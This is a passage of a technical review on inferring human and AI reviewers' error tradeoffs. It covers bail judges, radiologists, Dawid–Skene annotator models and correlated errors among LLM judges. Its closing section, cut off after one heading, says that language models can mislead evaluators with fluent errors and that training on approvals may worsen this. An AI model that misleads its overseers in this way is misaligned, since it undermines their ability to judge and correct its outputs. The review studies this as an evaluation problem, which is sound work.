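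The median has another advantage, which Robertson and colleagues take from voting theory. No member can move the result closer to their own threshold by misreporting. For example, the strictest reviewer's threshold is already above the median, so that reviewer can't raise the median by rejecting even more drafts.

For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the strictest reviewer came to think a false approval was 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 32 times, the median would stay at 0.8. A company that wants to give weight to rare but severe harms may prefer a higher point in the distribution, such as the threshold that three-quarters of reviewers would accept. Robertson and colleagues' method can estimate such points too, though their experiments suggest that it may fail in parts of the distribution where few raters' thresholds lie.

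The median threshold can also be one that no reviewer holds. If half the reviewers have a threshold of 0.5 and the other half 0.95, every value in between is a median. A draft at 0.7 always gets about half the votes, so the repeated test at that point may never end. Opinions about AI systems can divide in a similar way. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) describes a crowdsourcing study of a job-matching system in which participants were sorted into five clusters by their preferences. Participants in two clusters cared relatively more about correctly turning down bad matches, and those in two others cared relatively more about finding good ones.

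### Comparing whole error tables

An analyst can also learn a person's tradeoff without using individual cases, by showing them the results of two decision rules and asking which is better. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, called metric elicitation, with the example of a doctor who compares systems for diagnosing cancer.

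Suppose one automated reviewer approves 20 bad drafts and rejects 300 good ones, while another approves 60 bad drafts and rejects 50 good ones. Someone who prefers the stricter reviewer accepts 250 extra false rejections to avoid 40 false approvals, so they must consider a false approval at least 6.25 times as bad as a false rejection. This means c is at least 0.86. Hiranandani and colleagues choose each comparison so that the answers repeatedly halve the remaining range for c, and they prove that no method needs substantially fewer comparisons. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) extended a version of the method to include considerations such as price and speed, and tested it on synthetic data.

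This approach avoids many of the problems of inverse decision theory. The person doesn't judge any drafts, so overconfidence, missing evidence and careless reading of them can't distort the answer. The analyst needs correctly labelled drafts to count each system's errors, but doesn't need a probability for every draft.

People may not know how they feel about a table of error counts. Robertson and colleagues prefer decisions on cases for this reason, and *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) calls the use of abstract and possibly unrealistic tables "not very operational". There is some evidence from medicine that stated and observed preferences differ. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites research in which doctors' intuitive estimates of their treatment thresholds did not match the thresholds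 in their actual decisions. Neither threshold is automatically right, because the observed one also reflects the doctors' mistakes about risk.

### Choosing an item with a known probability

To ask a reviewer about a draft with q = 0.7, the analyst must already know that 70% of drafts with the same visible evidence are acceptable. The programmer sets this probability in a simulation, but for real AI outputs someone has to estimate it from labelled drafts.

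The four questions in the first table need groups of similar drafts with acceptance rates of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Estimating each rate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 384, 288, 168 and 90 correctly labelled drafts, respectively. Experts would therefore have to check about 930 drafts before a reviewer could judge four. Using a record of past decisions also requires estimated probabilities, so choosing the cases saves the reviewer's time but not necessarily the experts'.

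Errors in q also limit the precision of bisection. Ramdas and colleagues analysed a rater who answers consistently, but about a value that differs from the intended one by a random amount of up to σ in either direction. The error falls exponentially with the number of questions, n, until it is about as large as σ, and then only in proportion to σ/√n. If σ = 0.05, an error of 0.003 takes about 280 questions, ignoring constants, compared with eight when the probabilities are exact. Choosing the cases is still more accurate than taking them at random, which gives an error proportional to √(σ/n). But these results assume that the errors in q are balanced, and choosing the cases does not correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

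Chosen items may also change how the reviewer behaves. A reviewer who usually sees good drafts and suddenly gets one doubtful draft after another may conclude that the model has become worse, even though selecting a draft for its visible evidence doesn't change the probability that it is acceptable. The reviewer would then start rejecting drafts they would have approved in ordinary work, and the analyst would overestimate c.

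The method makes most sense for a company with many reviewers. Once experts have labelled enough drafts to build a bank of test items, the company can estimate each reviewer's threshold from a few decisions. But if a new model changes how often drafts with the same visible evidence are acceptable, the experts have to label a new set.

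## Radiologists and bail judges, and how to separate skill from preference

Every method so far needs a probability for each case, based on the evidence the rater used. Nobody can supply one for a radiologist looking at an X-ray or a judge facing a defendant, because much of what they notice is never recorded. The analyst sees only the decisions and the outcomes of some cases. Raters with the same preferences may also decide differently because some read the evidence better.

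### How low skill passes for strictness

Suppose 80% of a model's drafts are acceptable and two reviewers both have c = 0.8, so both consider a false approval four times as bad as a false rejection. They differ only in sensitivity, d′, which measures how well they tell good drafts from bad ones. Multiplying the cost ratio of 4 by the prior odds of a bad draft (0.25) gives a required likelihood ratio of 1, so both reviewers should put their criterion midway between the two bell curves.

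| | Skilled reviewer (d′ = 2) | Less skilled reviewer (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good drafts rejected | 16% | 31% |
| Share of bad drafts approved | 16% | 31% |
| Share of all drafts approved | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Expected loss per draft | 0.051 | 0.099 |

A manager who sees only the approval rates will probably think the less skilled reviewer is stricter. An analyst who assumed d′ = 2 for both would conclude that this reviewer considers a false approval nearly 8 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 4 times.

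Asking the less skilled reviewer to approve as many drafts as the skilled one would raise the expected loss slightly, from 0.099 to 0.101 per draft, because the extra approvals would include too many bad drafts. Training that raised the reviewer's sensitivity to 2 would halve the loss.

Low skill can look like leniency too. If both reviewers had c = 0.5, the skilled one would approve 84% of drafts and the less skilled one 94%, because the less skilled reviewer rarely has evidence strong enough to outweigh the presumption that a draft is fine.

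### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tried to separate skill from preference in radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses, using millions of chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is on duty, so radiologists working at the same place and time get similar patients. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it is close to random, although nobody deliberately randomizes it.

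They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how they weighed the two errors, so the result is hard to explain unless some radiologists are better than others at reading X-rays.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a preference between the two errors. They estimated that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia about 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis. If we treat a diagnosis as an approval, c is about 0.13. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Because a missed case is so much worse than a false diagnosis, less skilled radiologists do best to diagnose doubtful patients more readily. Chan and colleagues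 also found that policies to improve skill would do more good than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose.

Two people with the same values can produce this pattern. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia, and both consider a missed case 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis.

| | Radiologist with d′ = 3 | Radiologist with d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 74 | 95 |
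| Missed cases | 6 | 16 |
| Correct diagnoses | 44 | 34 |
| False diagnoses | 30 | 61 |

An analyst who knows how many patients have pneumonia can fill in the last two rows from the first two. If 50 patients have it and the radiologist misses 6, the other 44 must be among the 74 diagnosed, so 30 diagnoses are false. Under the bell-curve model, the two error rates determine the radiologist's sensitivity and criterion, and the criterion gives c ≈ 0.13 for both radiologists.

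Random assignment makes this possible because it gives every radiologist about the same share of patients with pneumonia. The analyst still doesn't know what that share is, because doctors treat the patients who are diagnosed and nobody checks afterward which of them had pneumonia. Without further assumptions, Chan and colleagues can only partially identify skill and preference. They get single figures by assuming a particular form for the evidence radiologists see.

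The count of missed cases is also imperfect, since some patients may have fallen ill after the X-ray, but the model allows for this. Because assignment might not be random enough, Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis at the hospitals with the strongest evidence of random assignment. A harder problem is that inferring preferences from radiologists' thresholds requires assuming that radiologists know how skilled they are. If a radiologist overestimates their own skill, the analyst would misjudge their preferences, just as with an overconfident reviewer.

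Skill in this sense includes effort and equipment as well as talent. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary tract infection, and defines a more skilled doctor as one who receives a less noisy signal about the patient. The noise depends partly on how closely the doctor reads the medical history and partly on whether the practice has a microscope and someone trained to use it. Similarly, a code reviewer who can run a program gets a less noisy signal than one who can only read it.

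### A range for c from error rates alone

An analyst can learn something about c without assuming bell curves. Let a be the share of approved outputs that were good, and r the share of rejected outputs that were good. Suppose the rater had instead rejected everything they approved.

Approving these outputs has an average loss of c(1 − a), and rejecting them all would have an average loss of (1 − c)a. A rater who decides well can't lower the average loss by rejecting them all, so c(1 − a) ≤ (1 − c)a. As with the threshold rule, this simplifies to c ≤ a.

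The same argument for approving everything the rater had rejected gives r ≤ c. Therefore

r ≤ c ≤ a.

If 40% of rejected outputs and 93% of approved outputs were good, c is between 0.40 and 0.93. The rater may consider a false approval anywhere from two-thirds to about 13 times as bad as a false rejection.

In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2015) proved that choices fit the standard model of a rational decision-maker with imperfect information exactly when no such wholesale switch would help. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) call shares like a and r revealed posteriors. If the rater is calibrated, each share is the average of the probabilities the rater gave to outputs being good when making that decision. If every approved output seemed at least c likely to be good, the average over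 approved outputs must be at least c.

The analyst doesn't need to know what evidence the rater saw, how skilled they are or how their evidence varies, but without this information can only place the rater's tradeoff within a wide range. Narrowing the range requires more information, because the rater may have been able to sort the outputs into only two groups, like a doctor with few test results.

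For the two reviewers with c = 0.8, the range is 0.43 to 0.95 for the skilled one and 0.64 to 0.90 for the less skilled one. The ranges overlap, so an analyst who calculated them would not conclude that the reviewers have different values. The less skilled reviewer has the narrower range because their approved and rejected piles are both closer to the overall mix of drafts. A reviewer who never made a mistake would have r = 0 and a = 1, so the analyst would learn nothing about that reviewer's values.

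Splitting the outputs into groups can narrow the range for c, provided c is the same in every group. Suppose that 20% of the rejected drafts and 98% of the approved drafts about refunds were good, and that for drafts about deliveries the figures were 55% and 85%. The reviewer's c must satisfy both pairs of limits, so it is between 0.55 and 0.85. But if only 50% of the approved drafts about warranties were good, the limits would conflict, because c would have to be both at most 0.50 and at least 0.55.

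### Looking for judges whom no preference can explain

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turned such conflicts into a test and applied it to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. These judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Releasing a defendant corresponds to approving an output, so a false approval is releasing someone who fails to appear, and a false rejection is detaining someone who would have appeared.

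The test checks whether a judge's decisions could be optimal under some loss function in a broad class, given accurate beliefs about defendants. It allows for any private information the judge may have, such as an impression of the defendant in the courtroom. If no combination of loss function and private information can explain the decisions, Rambachan says that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes.

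A judge fails by misranking defendants, which means releasing a group that is riskier than one the judge detains. Private information can't explain a clear case of misranking, because if the judge had seen something reassuring about the released defendants that the records don't show, more of them would have turned up in court.

The test works only if some recorded features affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's values. For example, a record of missed court dates may make a defendant seem riskier without making detention seem less harmful. Rambachan proves that if every feature could change how bad the judge considers each error, the analyst could explain almost any pattern of decisions by giving each group of defendants its own c.

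### What detained defendants would have done

The court finds out whether a released defendant appears, but not whether a detained one would have, so the analyst can calculate a directly but not r. A judge might have had perfect information and detained only people who would have failed to appear, in which case r would be 0 and no decisions could fail the test.

Quasi-random assignment limits this excuse, because other judges release some of the defendants whom a strict judge would detain. As an invented example, suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 defendants with similar records.

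| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released and appeared | 51 | 72 |
| Released and failed to appear | 9 | 18 |
| Detained | 40 | 10 |

Between 18 and 28 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants would fail to appear if all were released. The upper limit assumes that all ten detained defendants would fail. Because the court assigns cases almost at random, the same limits apply to the strict judge's 100 defendants. Nine of them failed to appear after release, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 detained defendants would have failed. At least 21 of the 40, or 52.5%, would have appeared.

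The strict judge's c is therefore at least 0.525. It is also at most 0.85, because 51 of the 60 released defendants appeared. Now suppose the same judge releases some defendants who have often missed court dates, and half of them fail to appear. Those releases imply that c is at most 0.50, which contradicts the lower limit of 0.525. If missed court dates affect only the judge's predictions, no single c can explain both sets of decisions.

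### How many judges failed

Rambachan analysed about 569,000 decisions made in New York between November 2008 and November 2013, and tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. The data still had too few cases to compare defendants on every recorded feature at once. Even reducing the features to yes-or-no values would have produced 134,062 groups, with about four cases in each.

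He therefore trained a statistical model to predict failures to appear, using defendants whom other judges had released, and sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. For each of the 25 judges, he compared the released defendants in the riskier half with the detained defendants in the safer half. He used the most lenient fifth of judges to set limits on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

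After a correction for testing many judges at once, six of the 25 judges (24%) failed, both when c had to be the same for all defendants and when it could vary with the defendant's race. Five (20%) failed when c could vary with race and age, and eight (32%) failed when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. These figures are lower bounds on how many judges make mistakes, since the test doesn't detect every mistake.

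All the largest misrankings involved defendants in the two riskiest or two safest groups. Where the data were informative, the failing judges behaved as though the difference in risk between the extreme groups were smaller than it was. Rambachan suggests they may pay too little attention to some of the recorded features.

He also simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided only the extreme cases, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, no matter how bad an unnecessary detention was assumed to be relative to a failure to appear. When it decided every case, the results were sometimes worse, probably because the judges had useful information about the less extreme cases that the algorithm lacked. A company whose reviewers misrank cases in a similar way might also do better to automate only the extreme cases.

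### Objections to the test

The main objection is that a judge may fail the test because the analyst is wrong about the judge's values. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but the data don't record. Suppose defendants with young children miss court more often, and a judge considers detaining them worse than detaining others. The judge will release some of them despite their higher risk, and may fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that they are testing the judge's predictions together with their own assumptions about the judge's values.

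Their reply is that the finding holds under several assumptions about which features matter to judges. Those assumptions cover race, age and the charge, but they can't cover a feature that nobody recorded. Allowing c to vary with more features should make the test easier to pass, yet the share of judges who failed was highest when c could vary with race and the charge. This is probably because the risk groups differed between versions of the test, which made misrankings easier to detect in some versions than in others.

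Judges may also care about more than whether the defendant appears in court, even if they aren't supposed to. A judge who detains people likely to commit new crimes would seem to misrank defendants by their risk of failing to appear. Rambachan repeated the analysis with any misconduct, including a new arrest, as the outcome and found similar results.

The analysis also depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and found no significant differences except among young black defendants. That exception matters somewhat, because most of the largest misrankings involved black defendants, but the differences he found were small. He also got similar results from a method that doesn't rely on random assignment. It instead assumes that detained defendants are at most a certain number of times as likely to fail to appear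 as released ones.

Other researchers have handled the missing outcomes with stronger assumptions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used lenient judges' cases to estimate what strict judges' detainees would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the study simulated outcomes under several assumptions about what the judges had seen. Rambachan objects that the study pooled all the judges. Its conclusions about judges' mistakes therefore depend on the assumption that all the judges share the same values and the same quality of private information. The radiologists appear to violate that assumption.

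In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used differences between judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those who were detained. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained after accounting for differences in risk. Rambachan warns that when no judge releases nearly everyone, estimates made by extending a trend across judges can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend.

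He makes a similar criticism of models like the one for radiologists, which assume that a known family of probability distributions describes what the decision-maker sees. His own test avoids this assumption, but it gives a range for c instead of a single estimate and does not measure skill. Passing the test also does not show that a judge's beliefs are accurate. A judge who overestimates everyone's risk by a similar amount will still rank defendants correctly and may pass, but the threshold that fits the decisions will not be the judge's c.

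### Assigning AI outputs to reviewers at random

Hospitals and courts assign cases only approximately at random, but a company can fully randomize which reviewer gets each AI output. Without random assignment, reviewers may choose their own work, or managers may send the hardest drafts to the most experienced people, and a reviewer's low approval rate may only mean that they received worse drafts. The company should randomize separately for each model version and period. Otherwise, a reviewer who was on holiday when a better model arrived would look stricter than colleagues who were working. Rambachan compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year for a similar reason.

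Random assignment also helps when the company learns only about the drafts it sends out, perhaps because customers complain about the bad ones. Suppose the two reviewers with c = 0.8 each receive 1,000 randomly assigned drafts. The skilled reviewer approves 705, of which 673 are good, and the less skilled reviewer approves 615, of which 553 are good. Because assignment was random, the less skilled reviewer's drafts must also have included at least about 673 good ones. That reviewer therefore rejected at least about 120 good drafts, or 31% of the 385 rejected.

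This puts the less skilled reviewer's c between 0.31 and 0.90, even though nobody has checked any rejected drafts. The method gives no lower limit for the skilled reviewer, because no colleague approved more good drafts. It works best for studying strict or unskilled reviewers in a team where at least one member approves many good drafts.

A company can do better than a court because an expert can check rejected drafts without sending them to anyone. Suppose 40% of the drafts a reviewer rejected and 93% of those the reviewer approved are good. Estimating each share to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 randomly chosen rejected drafts and 100 approved ones. The expert only has to judge whether each draft is acceptable, whereas the earlier methods require an estimate of how likely that looked from what the reviewer saw. More labels would make the limits on the reviewer's c, 0.40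 and 0.93, more precise but would not bring them closer together. To narrow the range, the company would have to compare different kinds of drafts and assume that c is the same for all of them.

Labels are necessary because we can learn very little from how often raters agree with an AI system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the positive findings and 97.2% of the negative findings of an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists who never made a mistake would produce the same figures if 15.9% of the system's positive findings and 2.8% of its negative ones were wrong, so the difference doesn't show that the radiologists were more suspicious of positive findings.

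The same study shows that random assignment is of limited use when each person makes few decisions. A quarter of the radiologists found clots in 4.35% of scans or fewer, and another quarter in 12.5% or more. But half of them read no more than 3.6 scans a month, so some of this spread is due to chance. A radiologist whose true rate is 10% could easily record anything from 7% to 13% over 100 scans. The New York judges had at least 5,000 cases each, and most still passed a test that may have been too weak to detect any errors they made.

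## Crowd annotators and error rates without an answer key

An analyst can turn a reviewer's error rates into a range for c, but measuring those rates normally requires someone to check which outputs were acceptable. If several people have judged the same outputs, their agreements and disagreements can partly replace that check. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for use with medical records, where a patient's true condition is often unknown. Their example used anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic reanalyse these ratings in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023).

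### Estimating three reviewers' error rates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Eva each review the same 10,000 drafts, and nobody knows which are acceptable. The analyst starts with only the first four columns of this invented table and uses the method to work out the last.

| Ana | Ben | Eva | Drafts | Probability that the draft is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Approve | 4,544 | 0.998 |
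| Approve | Approve | Reject | 516 | 0.98 |
| Approve | Reject | Approve | 2,016 | 0.96 |
| Reject | Approve | Approve | 576 | 0.88 |
| Approve | Reject | Reject | 324 | 0.67 |
| Reject | Approve | Reject | 164 | 0.34 |
| Reject | Reject | Approve | 864 | 0.25 |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | 996 | 0.02 |

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess about the drafts and improves it.

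1. Assume that the majority is always right. This makes 7,652 drafts acceptable and 2,348 unacceptable.
2. Calculate each reviewer's approval rates on that assumption. Ana approved 92% of the acceptable drafts and 14% of the unacceptable ones. The figures are 74% and 7% for Ben, and 93% and 37% for Eva.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each draft is acceptable. An acceptable draft that only Ana approves has a probability of 0.765 × 0.925 × 0.263 × 0.067 ≈ 0.0125, and an unacceptable one has a probability of 0.235 × 0.138 × 0.930 × 0.632 ≈ 0.0191. Such a draft is therefore acceptable with probability 0.0125/0.0316, or about 0.40.
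4. Return to step 2, counting each of those 324 drafts as 0.40 of an acceptable draft and 0.60 of an unacceptable one. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

The probability for drafts that only Ana approved rises to 0.48 in the next round and settles at 0.67, so the method rates these drafts as probably acceptable even though most raters rejected them. It estimates that 80% of all drafts are acceptable. It also estimates that Ana approves 90% of the acceptable drafts and 10% of the unacceptable ones, Ben 70% and 10%, and Eva 90% and 40%. These are exactly the rates used to create the invented table. Ben's rates put his c between 0.57 and 0.97.

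Pullin and colleagues point out that when there are few items, the algorithm often estimates a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. They avoid this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are better than chance.

### Why it takes three reviewers

Ana approves 74% of drafts and Ben approves 58%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both approve 42.9% of drafts, but they both approve 50.6%. The excess of 0.0768 arises because both are responding to whether the draft is acceptable. It equals

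π(1 − π) × D(Ana) × D(Ben),

where π is the share of drafts that are acceptable and D is how much more often a reviewer approves acceptable drafts than unacceptable ones.

The excess is 0.064 for Ana and Eva, and 0.048 for Ben and Eva. Multiplying the two excesses that involve Ana and dividing by the one for Ben and Eva gives π(1 − π) × D(Ana)² = 0.1024. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out these equations and an additional one based on how the three decisions vary together. In this example, the additional equation gives π(1 − π) = 0.16, so |D(Ana)| = 0.8. Two reviewers would provide only two approval rates and one excess, too few figures to find five unknowns.

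But π(1 − π) is 0.16 whether π is 0.8 or 0.2. The same decisions would arise if only 20% of drafts were acceptable and all three reviewers approved bad drafts more often than good ones. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, rule this out by assuming that one chosen rater approves good items more often than bad ones. They also show that two raters are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of good items and each rater has the same error rates in both groups.

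All of this requires the reviewers' errors to be independent given whether a draft is acceptable. Among acceptable drafts, Ben must be as likely to reject one that Ana approved as one that she rejected, and the same must hold among unacceptable drafts.

The method doesn't supply the posterior probability q(x) that inverse decision theory needs. The probabilities in the table depend on the other reviewers' votes, which Ana didn't see, and on her own. Leaving out her vote doesn't solve the problem. If Ben's and Eva's votes give a draft a probability q of being acceptable, Ana approves it with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. This reaches 50% at q = 0.5, so an analyst who took the 50% point as her threshold would conclude that c is 0.5. Any reviewer with Ana's error rates would give that result, whatever their c.

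### Estimating annotators' thresholds

In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues replaced the two error rates with a model of how annotators decide. Each image has a true signal, such as how much a bird looks like a duck, and each annotator sees it with added noise. Each annotator also has a competence and a threshold, which correspond to sensitivity (d′) and the criterion in signal detection theory. The algorithm alternates between estimating the images' signals and estimating the annotators' competence and thresholds, and it usually converges within 20 rounds.

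They tested the model on images labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the simplest test, 20 people judged whether each of 180 blurred ellipses was more vertical than horizontal. The algorithm was not given the right answers, but its estimates of each person's competence and threshold closely matched those calculated from the answers.

Another test used 240 photographs and asked 40 people per photograph whether it showed a duck. They fell into roughly three groups. One accepted only ducks, one accepted ducks and grebes, and one accepted ducks, grebes and geese. The model labelled 75.4% of images correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for a rival method that allowed for competence and difficulty but not for thresholds.

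Welinder and colleagues interpret a high threshold as a sign that the annotator considers false positives costly. But like any criterion, the threshold also depends on how common the annotator thinks positives are. Let λ be the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. For an annotator who decides optimally, rearranging the earlier formula for the best criterion gives

c/(1 − c) = π/(1 − π) × e^(λd′),

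where π is the share of items the annotator believes are positive. Applied to the three reviewers, with error rates converted into d′ and λ, it gives these cost ratios:

| | d′ | λ | Cost ratio if they know 80% of drafts are acceptable | Cost ratio if they believe 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.56 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 1.81 | 0.38 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Eva | 1.53 | −0.51 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

Eva's votes alone don't show whether her negative threshold comes from wanting to avoid false rejections or from believing that most drafts are acceptable. If she knows that 80% of drafts are acceptable, she must consider a false approval 1.8 times as bad as a false rejection. If she wrongly believes that only half are acceptable, she must consider a false approval less than half as bad as a false rejection.

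The duck photographs show a different kind of false belief. An annotator who thinks grebes are ducks will say yes to many photographs without ducks, however much they dislike false positives. In a model with a single scale, this error could look like a low threshold. Welinder and colleagues avoid that by representing each image by several signals and letting the weights vary between annotators.

### When every reviewer believes the same error

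The majority's score of only 68.3% on ducks means that many people were making the same mistakes. If 40 people were each right only 60% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 unacceptable drafts in the first example contain an error written so fluently that Ana, Ben and Eva all approve them. They judge the other drafts as before. The model now counts the 500 unanimous approvals as evidence that the drafts are good and the reviewers are accurate.

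| | Estimated from votes | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts acceptable | 84% | 80% |
| Unacceptable drafts Ana approves | 13% | 32.5% |
| Unacceptable drafts Ben approves | 11% | 32.5% |
| Unacceptable drafts Eva approves | 41% | 55% |
| Chance that a unanimously approved draft is acceptable | 99.8% | 90% |

The estimates fit the new vote counts perfectly, so the analyst has no sign that they are wrong. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would only make the false conclusion look more certain. If only two of three raters share their errors, their agreement makes both look too accurate and makes the third look worse, even though the third may be the only one to notice the problem. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how such dependence between medical tests distorts their estimated error rates.

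Welinder and colleagues' model allows some images to be harder for everyone to label, which explains some of the errors annotators share. But a bad draft that looks good to everyone gets the same pattern of votes as a good draft, so we can't tell them apart from the votes alone.

Ameur and colleagues suggest allowing for limited dependence between judges and reporting a range. In one simulated example, the true success rate of an AI agent was 0.525. Assuming three judges were independent gave an estimate of 0.502, while allowing for the dependence built into the simulation gave a range from 0.413 to 0.597. The analyst can't estimate that allowance from the three judges' votes and has to get it from another source.

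### How often AI judges share errors

Companies increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, and these judges share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

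*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also measured correlated errors, in judges that choose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.206. By a standard formula, averaging ten such judges is only as precise as averaging 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent ones.

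Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made its errors more independent. On one benchmark, however, the majority vote of the three strong judges was more accurate than that of the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%. The best panel for estimating error rates from votes might therefore differ from the best panel for getting the right answers.

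Judges' votes can have a low correlation even when their majority is unreliable. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers to simulate errors concentrated in a group of judges that favoured responses in a certain position. As these errors became more common, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent while their majority became less reliable.

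The method can still be useful when its assumptions don't quite hold. Hanada and Futami tested it on photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by three people whose errors may not have been independent. They used the labels to adjust a classifier's stated probabilities. Adjusting them to match the average label reduced the apparent calibration error from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points but increased the error against the reference labels. Correcting for the annotators' estimated error rates improved calibration against those reference labels. But the task was easy for people, and a wrong answer was unlikely to be persuasive.

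The number of items also affects how much the Dawid–Skene method improves on a simple average. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five AI judges' ratings of news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid–Skene results had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a simple average. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method, which gives each judge a sensitivity and a set of thresholds, scored 0.550 with 50 summaries. On a five-point scale, it has fewer quantities to estimate than Dawid–Skene. For approve-or-reject decisions, both methods estimate two numbers per judge, so much of this advantage may disappear.

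### Mixing in items with known answers

A company can avoid the independence assumption by giving reviewers some drafts whose correct verdicts it already knows. Measuring a false-approval rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 unacceptable drafts. To find that many, experts have to check about 690 drafts if 20% are unacceptable, or about 2,760 if only 5% are. The company can reuse the 138 drafts for every reviewer, but each reviewer still has to judge all of them.

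Planting errors in good drafts is cheaper, but planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own errors. If so, the company would underestimate how often reviewers approve bad drafts. Reviewers may also recognise test items and check them more carefully.

Even real items can be unrepresentative. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that assessed agents carrying out tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18–48% in the longest. Testing the judges mostly on short tasks would therefore greatly overstate how well they perform on long ones. Covering every kind of task requires many labelled examples. When Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, 600 labelled examples adequately covered only 21% of an agent's work, and 4,800 covered 80%.

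They recommend having experts check a random sample of ordinary outputs instead. The sample then represents the real work, and if the company draws it after reviewers have made their decisions, reviewers can't treat the sampled items differently. In a simulation where judges increasingly made the same errors, the average error in an agent's estimated success rate rose from 0.009 to 0.034 when the analyst used votes alone. It stayed between 0.006 and 0.010 when experts checked a random 10% of outputs.

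A much smaller check can reveal a shared blind spot. In the example with the fluent error, the votes imply that only about one in 500 unanimously approved drafts is unacceptable, but the true figure is one in ten. An expert who checked 50 of these drafts at random would find five bad ones on average, with only a 0.5% chance of finding none. This works only if the expert can see the error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the same fluent text persuades the expert, the measured error rates describe agreement with the expert instead of correctness.

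## Evaluators misled by language models

A reviewer who is fooled by a fluent error approves a bad draft without having decided that bad drafts are tolerable. An analyst who assumes the reviewer's beliefs are calibrated will still take the approval as evidence of a lower c. The emergency doctor who ignored the blood test did not mislead the analyst in this way, because the doctor's beliefs were right for the evidence they used. Language models can give reviewers wrong beliefs about a draft, and training the models on people's approvals may make those beliefs less accurate still.

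### How a false belief passes for a preference

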